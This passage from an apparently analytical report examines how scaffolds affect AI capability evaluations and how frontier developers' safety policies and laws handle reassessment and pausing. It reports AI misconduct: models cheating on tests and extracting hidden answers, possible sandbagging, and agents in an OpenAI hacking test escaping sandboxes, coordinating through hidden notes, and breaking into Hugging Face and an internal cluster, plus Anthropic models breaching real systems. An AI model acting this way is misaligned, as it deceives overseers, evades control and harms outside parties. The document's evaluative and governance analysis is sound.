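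1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. With 12 attempts and 2 successes, the chance for three tries is 1 − 120/220, or about 45%. Coverage is the average of this figure over all the tasks.

Coverage usually rises with *k* and then levels off. The level it reaches roughly measures what the agent can do at all. The invented figures below show two ways adding code search might improve an agent.

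| Scaffold | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, running tests | 30% | 48% | 50% |
| S2, if search only makes the agent more reliable | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| S2, if search extends its reach | 42% | 58% | 61% |

The two versions of S2 look identical on a single try, and it takes many tries to see that one of them can solve tasks that S1 could not.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues predict that coverage will level off within each of the first three scaffolds, and at a higher level when a scaffold lets the agent reach things it couldn't before. The level should be able to keep rising during a run only in the fourth scaffold, S3, because only S3 lets the agent add to its own tools. If coverage levelled off at the same height in all four, the hypothesis would fail for these scaffolds. It would also lose its support if the gains shrank in every scaffold at the rate seen among human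 programmers, since ordinary editing habits would then explain the results.

Neither outcome would be final. An agent that fails 100 times may succeed on the next attempt, so coverage is a lower bound on what it can do, and measuring coverage requires tests that can tell a good answer from a bad one. A flat result for four simple scaffolds also wouldn't rule out gains from a fifth that somebody builds next year.

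A developer could still learn a lot by running this experiment on its own dangerous tasks. If better scaffolds only reduce the number of attempts the model needs, the developer can roughly estimate the model's limit from many attempts with the current scaffold, and the margin can be fairly small. If coverage rises with each new tool, the developer has no such estimate and should expect tools it hasn't thought of to raise coverage again.

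Scores from repeated tries can also overstate the danger. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes targets that an attacker can reset or copy from those that record earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures. For the second type, the score on a single try is a better guide to the danger.

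### Using a self-rewriting agent as a testing tool

Testers can have the agent do part of the elicitation. Wei and colleagues tried this with a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model on hacking exercises from a high-school competition. The same model attempted the tasks and proposed changes to its own prompts and workflow, with no help from people or stronger models. The starting agent solved 58% of the held-out tasks on a single try. With less than $36 of computing, the best method raised the success rate by more than 40% in a setting that allowed repeated attempts.

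Most of the methods helped. One of the simplest, in which the model revised the prompt for a task after failing it and then tried again, gained the most under this budget. It beat plain repetition, so even a high pass@k score can underestimate what an improvement loop on a small budget would achieve. Searching for a better workflow also worked, although scores varied considerably between versions. The model was weak and the exercises were easy by current standards, so these results don't show how much a leading model would gain.

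Wei and colleagues advise testers to raise the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and to show that it has stopped. The same advice applies to self-rewriting scaffolds, but a search for a better scaffold can stall and then improve again, as one did with Claude Opus 5.5. ELITE's rewriting run cost about $8, so a developer can afford many searches from different starting points. In some of them, a stronger model should write the scaffold, because users will be able to do the same.

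An automated search can overfit the practice tasks or select scaffolds that cheat, so people still need to hold some tasks back from the search and read the records of the best runs. A successful search also produces an unusually good hacking agent, which the developer has to protect about as carefully as the model's weights.

### Why a low score can mislead

The most common fault is too little effort. A small token budget makes the current model look weaker and hides how fast models are improving. AISI found that the trend in hacking ability over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A developer that tests with too few tokens may therefore set its margin too low and schedule its next assessment too late. METR treats failures on easy tasks as a warning sign, because a capable model that fails them probably has a poor scaffold.

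A test can also be too easy to show a model's limits. AISI's narrow hacking tasks would take a person up to 12 hours, and AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved the longest ones nearly every time, even at the lower token limit. Such a result gives only a lower bound on the length of task a model can do. The upper limit may be far higher for work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated the 50% time horizon for easily checked software tasks at between a month and several years as of March 2026, given good elicitation and a budget similar to the cost of human labour.

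METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities useful for AI research are nonetheless becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of the new tasks was to design tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. So agents can already help testers build better scaffolds, but people still have to invent the harder tests.

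#### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Redwood Research describes two ways to argue that this has not happened. A developer can give evidence that sandbagging is unlikely, for example that the model's scores fit the trend from earlier models and that it doesn't fail easy problems while solving hard ones. Or the developer can train the model on dangerous tasks, rewarding success, and check whether its performance on other dangerous tasks jumps.

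Training a model to stop holding back on tests works only if it also holds back on the training tasks and the reward can detect this. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. A model that held back on only one of the five test tasks would go through the whole process undetected. Human examples can also be a poor guide to the best performance, because agents often do well with methods that people wouldn't use.

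Redwood Research's analysis was written in the belief that models of the time could not sandbag in such a targeted way. That is less safe to assume now, because METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. This isn't evidence that the model held back, but it removes one reason to think it couldn't.

### METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol

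In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw written reasoning. It also provided a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold and answers to a questionnaire about risks. METR ran the model on its standard software tasks in ReAct, its simple general-purpose scaffold.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in that scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

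METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, so no plausible safety margin could cover the uncertainty.

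Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, but this takes time, and the model may find another loophole. METR also thinks the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the task affect how often a model cheats, so another scaffold might have produced different numbers.

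METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond other models in software and research, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based these judgments on the long-term trend in AI ability and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says that their review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

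METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible and that OpenAI had caught and shared other incidents. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether the model was behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour, and a test before release does not normally provide that access.

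### When the developer cannot rule a capability out

The same month, METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It had hoped to find one quickly by running the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the model solved some that every public model METR had tried before had failed. METR relied instead on the trend, a little extra evidence from Anthropic, and weaknesses it had seen in the model, such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success in open-ended research. From these it judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

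This is reasonable evidence, but it supports a weaker claim than a failed test does. Arguing from the trend means assuming that the model is not an exception, and a new scaffold could make it one. The conclusion is also about automating research, which is very demanding. A model can fall well short of that and still be dangerous at hacking, where success is easier to check and long runs help more.

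The developer can state only a lower limit on what the model can do with the scaffolds and budget it tested, as of the test date. If that limit is below the threshold but the tests can't rule out capability above the threshold, the developer can't argue that the release is safe because the model lacks the capability. It can delay the release while it builds harder tests, or assume that the model has the capability and rely on safeguards.

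The choice can differ from one danger to another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and describes safeguards to match. OpenAI judges that none of them reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement, so for that danger it still relies on the models' limited capability.

Assuming the worst doesn't solve the problem for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards. A developer that can't rule out a catastrophic capability should keep the model's weights on its own servers until it can.

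## What do company rules and laws require, and when must a model be assessed again?

When tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, the developer's written safety policy usually determines what happens next. Such a policy sets capability thresholds, lists the safeguards a model needs once it passes one, and specifies when staff must reassess the model. Most of the wording is about models, so readers have to work out what the policy requires when the scaffold improves but the weights stay the same.

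Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains its thresholds, and its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework in May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applies the Preparedness Framework to a model called Astra.

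### What counts as automating AI research

The policies cover hacking, weapons and other dangers, but their thresholds for AI research are the most relevant to self-improving agents, because a model that can do AI research can probably also build better scaffolds. Anthropic singles out AI research because speeding it up could bring on all the other threats very quickly.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
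|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all its research staff at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation | High: as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated AI research | Acceleration: use of the model has substantially sped up AI progress. Automation: it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
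| What follows | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, reports with outside review | High: stronger security. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security for the weights, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Scaffolds in tests | No specific rule | The best available | Scaffolds like those people will probably build |
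| New assessment | A report every 3 to 6 months, with extra updates for much more capable or riskier models | For new models, major new agents and big changes in deployment, plus a six-monthly check on reports | After further training, if the model has become materially more capable |

Under Anthropic's test, progress has doubled when one year brings as much improvement in overall capability as two years would have brought before. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so a year of doubled progress needs an effective scaleup of about 81, not 2 × 9 = 18.

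Doubling researchers' productivity might fall well short of this. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient within the year (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

The pace of progress must be double what Anthropic would have expected, and double the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the speed-up. In July, Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. So if the research was getting harder, models could be doing a large share of it and the company could still be below this part of the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

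It is unclear how scaffolds count toward the test, because the test concerns capability as a whole but the example counts only compute and algorithms. A scaffold worth a ninefold increase in compute on most tasks would by itself turn an ordinary year's factor of 9 into 81. The recent comparisons of scaffolds give no sign of a general-purpose one that good, but a company that tracked its progress using models without scaffolds would miss whatever its scaffolds added. The test also measures the pace of progress across the whole field or company, so testing one model before release can't show whether it has been met.

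OpenAI sets a more demanding test for its Critical level. One sign of reaching it would be a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. A company whose rate of progress had doubled would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's Critical one, although it might already have reached OpenAI's High level. Reaching Critical has a harsher consequence than passing Anthropic's threshold, because OpenAI has to stop development.

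Google recommends less security against theft for a model that accelerates research than for one that automates it. One reason is that it expects the acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows", so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. Scaffolding that is easy to build weakens this argument, since a thief could have the stolen model rebuild some of the missing software. The argument is more convincing if Google's workflows depend on private data and huge computing resources, which an agent can't produce by writing code.

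### How good the testers' scaffold has to be

OpenAI has the most explicit rule. Its tests should approximate what an attacker could get out of the model, so testers use the model's most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI intends to publish the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound, because scaffolds keep improving. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats this and adds that the company allows for safety margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but does not specify their size.

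Google looks further ahead by aiming to test with scaffolding and computing budgets that reflect the systems people "will likely" produce with the model. It also sets an alert threshold below each critical one, to warn of models that might reach the critical level before their next full assessment. The gap between the two thresholds is in effect a safety margin, which Google can widen if progress speeds up. Its framework gives no numbers for this margin either.

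For AI research, Google can use its own rate of progress as evidence, because it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into the field than it does. This avoids much of the problem of unknown scaffolds, since the people with the most reason to build a good research scaffold already work at Google. The method doesn't carry over to weapons or to hacking, where an outsider may try much harder than Google's testers to get help from a model.

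Anthropic once set numerical requirements. Its first policy, from 2023, called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold margin of effective compute below a threshold. If better scaffolds gave a fivefold gain, the low end of Davidson and colleagues' range, only a factor of 1.2 would remain for errors in the test.

Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024, saying that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. It asked testers instead to match the effort of likely attackers and to estimate informally how later research would affect the results. Its own record supported this reasoning. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of changes that some of its earlier tests had left out basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers, and that the tests in one domain had not been designed to show a sixfold margin. It judged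 the risk of badly underestimating its models to be low.

Anthropic's current policy is a complete rewrite and has no rule about scaffolds or margins. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case that its models are dangerous, and to describe its tests and their results. Its testers may well use excellent scaffolds, but the policy doesn't require them to. Outsiders can judge the testing only from what the reports disclose.

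### Whether a better scaffold triggers a new assessment

If developers reassessed a model only after training it again, they wouldn't examine scaffolds that improved in the meantime. Google's rules work roughly this way. Anthropic and OpenAI have other triggers for reassessment, but these depend heavily on what the company notices and how it interprets what it notices.

Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new model. When a later round of training finishes, staff check whether the new version is materially more capable, looking at its size, origin and benchmark scores. Google repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. A new scaffold involves no training, so it triggers neither the check nor another full assessment.

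Google may test more often if the rate of progress suggests that its margin is too small, and it may update its assessment of a released model based on what it learns from monitoring, but it does not commit to doing either. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds improvements in the new version of the framework but concludes that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

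Anthropic used to have a rule that covered improvements made outside a model's weights. Its 2024 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", a term that normally includes scaffolds as well as fine-tuning.

The current policy sets a regular schedule instead. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models, and on internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It must do this even if it trains nothing, which answers the objection that only training triggers reassessment.

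But this answer is slow. Six months is about 4,380 hours, and one of ELITE's rewriting runs took about five, so a single user could complete more than 800 runs between two reports. Each report's cut-off date can also be up to 30 days before publication, so a change made just after one cut-off date could stay out of the public reports for almost seven months.

Anthropic's policy requires new reports on a schedule, with evidence about each model's abilities, but it does not require new measurements with new scaffolds. Anthropic could rely on results from the original release and argue that they still hold.

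Anthropic also promises updates between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. The second is when it finds that a model used inside the company may pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, and it must write up that finding within 30 days. An old model with a better scaffold is still the same model, so the first case probably doesn't cover it. The second could plausibly apply, because it refers to risks as well as models.

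OpenAI comes closest to requiring a separate assessment for a scaffold. Its *Preparedness Framework* applies to any "agentic system" that substantially advances what AI can do, including important agents that only OpenAI's staff use. It also applies when significant new features, or a change such as opening a model to fine-tuning, mean the existing assessment is no longer reasonable. OpenAI also commits to watching for new elicitation methods and reconsidering its tests "as needed".

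The *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires OpenAI to update the published report on a model that falls under EU law if OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously undermined its case for accepting the risk. The framework's examples are further training, a serious incident, and a model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk. Connecting an old model to a powerful new OpenAI agent would clearly count. A customer's own scaffold fits the last example poorly because it is not an integration into OpenAI's systems. But since these are only examples, the general rule would still cover an outsider's scaffold if OpenAI knew how much it added.

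OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can leave a report alone if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The first exception is the weak one, because if staff judge capabilities by the weights and OpenAI's own scaffold, they will find no change, however much scaffolds outside the company have improved.

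### Which scaffold changes the rules would catch

If an agent becomes much more capable but the model's weights stay the same, what the rules require depends heavily on who built the scaffold and who knows about it.

| Change | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer launches a much better agent product | Belongs in the next Risk Report | Needs an assessment if it substantially advances the frontier | No automatic trigger |
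| Staff build an agent that speeds up the developer's own research | Belongs in the next report, and perhaps in an update within 30 days | Needs an assessment if it substantially advances the frontier | Counts as evidence for the AI research thresholds |
| An outsider publishes a better scaffold | May affect the next report | May prompt new tests or an updated report | May prompt more frequent tests |
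| A customer builds a better scaffold and keeps it secret | Missed, unless misuse comes to light | Missed, unless misuse comes to light | Missed, unless misuse comes to light |

The rules are strongest where the developer controls the change. The developer knows when it is about to launch a product and can test the new agent first. When an outsider publishes a scaffold, the developer's staff have to find it, try it on the dangerous tasks and decide that the result matters. All three companies leave themselves a lot of discretion over that decision.

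Secret scaffolds are the hardest case, and cheap self-revision makes them more common. The developer may see none of the search that produces one, and that search can take an agent past a threshold between assessments. The developer can look for signs in the requests it receives, but a written trigger for reassessment has no effect until someone notices evidence of the scaffold.

Developers could partly make up for this by retesting on a schedule with the best scaffold they can find or generate at the time. They would be imitating the secret search instead of trying to detect it. None of the four documents requires such retesting. OpenAI's promise to follow new elicitation methods comes closest, but it sets no date.

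Assessing a model again after release is much less useful if its weights are open, because the developer cannot recall them. OpenAI treats publishing an existing model's weights as a change that can call for a new assessment, and any such review would come before the weights are released.

### What the law adds

The law now backs up parts of these policies. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Such laws tend to have the same strengths and gaps as the frameworks. For example, requiring a company to publish its framework will not add a rule about scaffolds if the framework has none.

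The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. A developer must describe how it assesses and reduces "systemic" risks, report on each model, and revise the report when the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Of the legal duties here, the duty to revise the report bears most directly on scaffolds, since it can apply when nobody has retrained the model. OpenAI's duty to update a report when integrations raise the risk and its six-monthly check both come from its commitments under the Code. METR (2025) published a framework document linked to the Code, with sections on updating model reports, monitoring after release and independent outside assessors.

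SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, sets similar rules in California. OpenAI uses the same document to comply with both sets of rules. For California, the document serves as the company's public framework for managing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's model reports also serve as the "transparency reports" the law requires. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the authorities.

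The legal rules cover smaller disasters than OpenAI's own policy does. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harm involving thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A scaffold that lets one criminal group shut down a hospital network could therefore cause harm that meets the first threshold but not the second.

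Incident reporting is the only legal duty that can apply to a secret scaffold, because an attack may reveal what an agent can do, though by then the harm has happened. Anthropic covers its legal compliance in separate documents, so its *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not fully describe what it must do under SB 53 or similar laws.

The US federal government relies on promises. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). Its four points centre on internal controls and independent audits. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, sees the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

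The accord had no deadlines. In December the White House published deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

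These steps could help with scaffolds, because a monitoring team could retest released models with new ones and an auditor could ask when it last did so. But none of the dated commitments sets how often a company must retest a model, and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline. If the standards due in January define the thing being tested as a model, the auditors may check the weights carefully and never look at the agents people build with them.

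### Promising to pause when rivals may not

Reassessing a model does little good if the developer ignores the result. In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective-action problem, because the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses development to improve its safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost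 reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The argument that one company's pause could increase risk depends on how much its rivals' risk rises in response. As an invented example, suppose three equally advanced companies each add a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, for a total of about 3%. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 2%. But if the first company's customers and researchers move to its rivals, which cut corners to absorb them, each rival might add 1.6%, for a total of about 3.2%. In this example, the pause increases the total only if the rivals' risk rises by more than half. Neither Anthropic nor its critics have published an estimate of the real effect, which could differ between a short delay to one release and a halt to all training.

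Anthropic has not given up pausing altogether. It still promises to delay development or release of a "highly capable" model, one past its threshold for automated AI research, in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
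- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Both conditions would be hard to meet. Several companies have models of similar strength, so Anthropic could seldom be sure of a long lead. The second promise no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. The promises are most likely to fail in a close race with at least one reckless participant, which is when people would most want somebody to stop.

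The other companies' rules are similarly flexible. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. It must confirm this rigorously, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google considers what other public models can already do, and it thinks the strictest security for model weights makes sense only if the whole field adopts it.

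Cheap scaffolds make it easier for a developer to argue that its own release adds little to the danger. Every developer can argue this once someone shows that a weaker open-weight model can carry out an attack in a good enough scaffold. Even if each of them is right, the total risk may still rise.

Critics object first that Anthropic broke a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Mowshowitz points out that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and treats this as a matter of trust. People may have joined the company, invested in it or argued against stricter laws because they believed it would pause when necessary. A promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, so a company that drops it under competitive pressure gives others less reason to believe its next promise.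 Anthropic's defenders can answer that a policy is better if it states what the company would really do. This is a fair defense of the new policy, but it implies that the old one misled people.

The broadest criticism came on November 18, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which it had organised and which it announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and alleges that the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Center's charges that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety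 bills.

The word "quietly" is hard to defend for the February change, since Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy in a public post and explained in the policy document why it will no longer act alone. The charge of racing is more serious because it applies to the collective-action argument itself. A company can't treat its rivals' speed as beyond its influence if its own releases help drive that speed. Anthropic would reply that the others would race without it. That prediction may be true, but Anthropic profits from acting on it.

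Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24. Hendrycks directs the Center, so this is the organiser's own count. The signatories disagree about pausing AI development. They include the heads of groups that campaign for a halt and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Their agreement is stronger evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for any particular rule.

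On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic had stated in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The decision shows that a company can pause without a binding promise, at least for a time. But Anthropic can lift the pause whenever it likes, and it is unclear whether it would keep the pause in place if a rival pulled ahead.

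Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also calls for legislation. He argues that safety depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his proposals, which include testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-level access, and a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A law that bound every developer would remove Anthropic's main reason for not promising to stop. The law would still have to define what it limits, and a speed limit on training runs would not slow down an agent that improves by rewriting its scaffold. A pause on general release also does not, by itself, stop a developer from using its newest models internally.

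## What safeguards does a developer need before it uses a model itself?

A developer's staff use a new model before anyone else. They have the company's best scaffolds and far more computing power than most customers, and part of their job is to build the model's successor. The safeguards that will protect the public may be unfinished or switched off for a test at that stage.

OpenAI controls its models more tightly during research than after release for three reasons, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article about OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The models haven't finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run much bigger systems than the public does, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And training involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

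OpenAI points out that a model with strong hacking skills could do harm without any malicious user, during development as well as after release. Identity checks and account bans do little about this risk. The developer in the hacking example can learn that its model solves 30 out of 100 tasks only by letting it try to hack, so the safety test may be the first dangerous use of the model.

### How much research agents already do

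OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day a person worked in the company's research organisation. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the people's. The ratio doesn't mean that agents do three quarters of the research, because an agent may spend an hour on something a person would do in five minutes, or the reverse. OpenAI also expects overall progress to speed up less than such figures suggest, because the work agents do badly becomes the bottleneck.

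OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 79% of the jobs that involved checking on a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models.

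The doubling of the success rate since March, from 23% to 46%, matters more for long projects than for single tasks. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row, and each succeeds or fails independently, an agent would finish it unaided about 2% of the time (0.46⁵), compared with about 0.06% in March (0.23⁵). Agents would still need help with nearly all such projects, but the chance of finishing one alone would be about 32 times higher than it was seven months earlier.

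According to the September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, so people still see much of what the agents do. A researcher who steps in to correct an agent may also notice that it is cheating or working outside its task. Nobody designed this as a safeguard, and it will weaken as the agents get better. The agents are already best at checking training runs, where a person might otherwise spot a problem with the next model.

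### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises what happened, and its longer technical report gives the details.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking by customers, since these would have hidden what the models could do. It also gave some agents far more tokens than its products allow. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but many of the sandboxes could use the same login to reach the same in-house service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI also had monitors that checked a model's chain of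 thought (its written reasoning) for signs of trouble. They covered most internal coding and many training runs, but not this test.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left one another notes on the software service and used it to reach the internet | One team noticed, but the leaders of the later response did not know how serious it was |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the service | Traced an alert to the test and decided not to stop it |
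| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and restarted hacking tests |
| July 8–13 | Got back online, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| July 19–21 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert, stopped the test, made the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected. Most of the activity came from a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never intended to release this model, so a policy of reviewing models only before release would not have covered it.

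The agents were looking for the answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they had read the public version of the test and believed they also had to show they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the later break-ins could not have raised their scores.

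Some agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing. Another hesitated because the target was a real company, then carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board.

OpenAI identified four causes in the models' behaviour: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. It found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent, for example, had to recreate a program without seeing it, but stole a copy and received a high reward. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, which could remove some of the motive to misbehave that better sandboxes would leave in place.

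OpenAI also tested how much the scaffold had contributed. In preliminary experiments, its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same hacking test when they ran with the scaffold and instructions from its products. This is reassuring for people who use those products, but much of the good behaviour depended on software that researchers had left out, and a customer who writes a new scaffold may leave it out too.

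OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. Staff also have to act on an alert. On June 27 they received one, traced it to the right test and found the message board, but let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that early signals could have led to a faster response.

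### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

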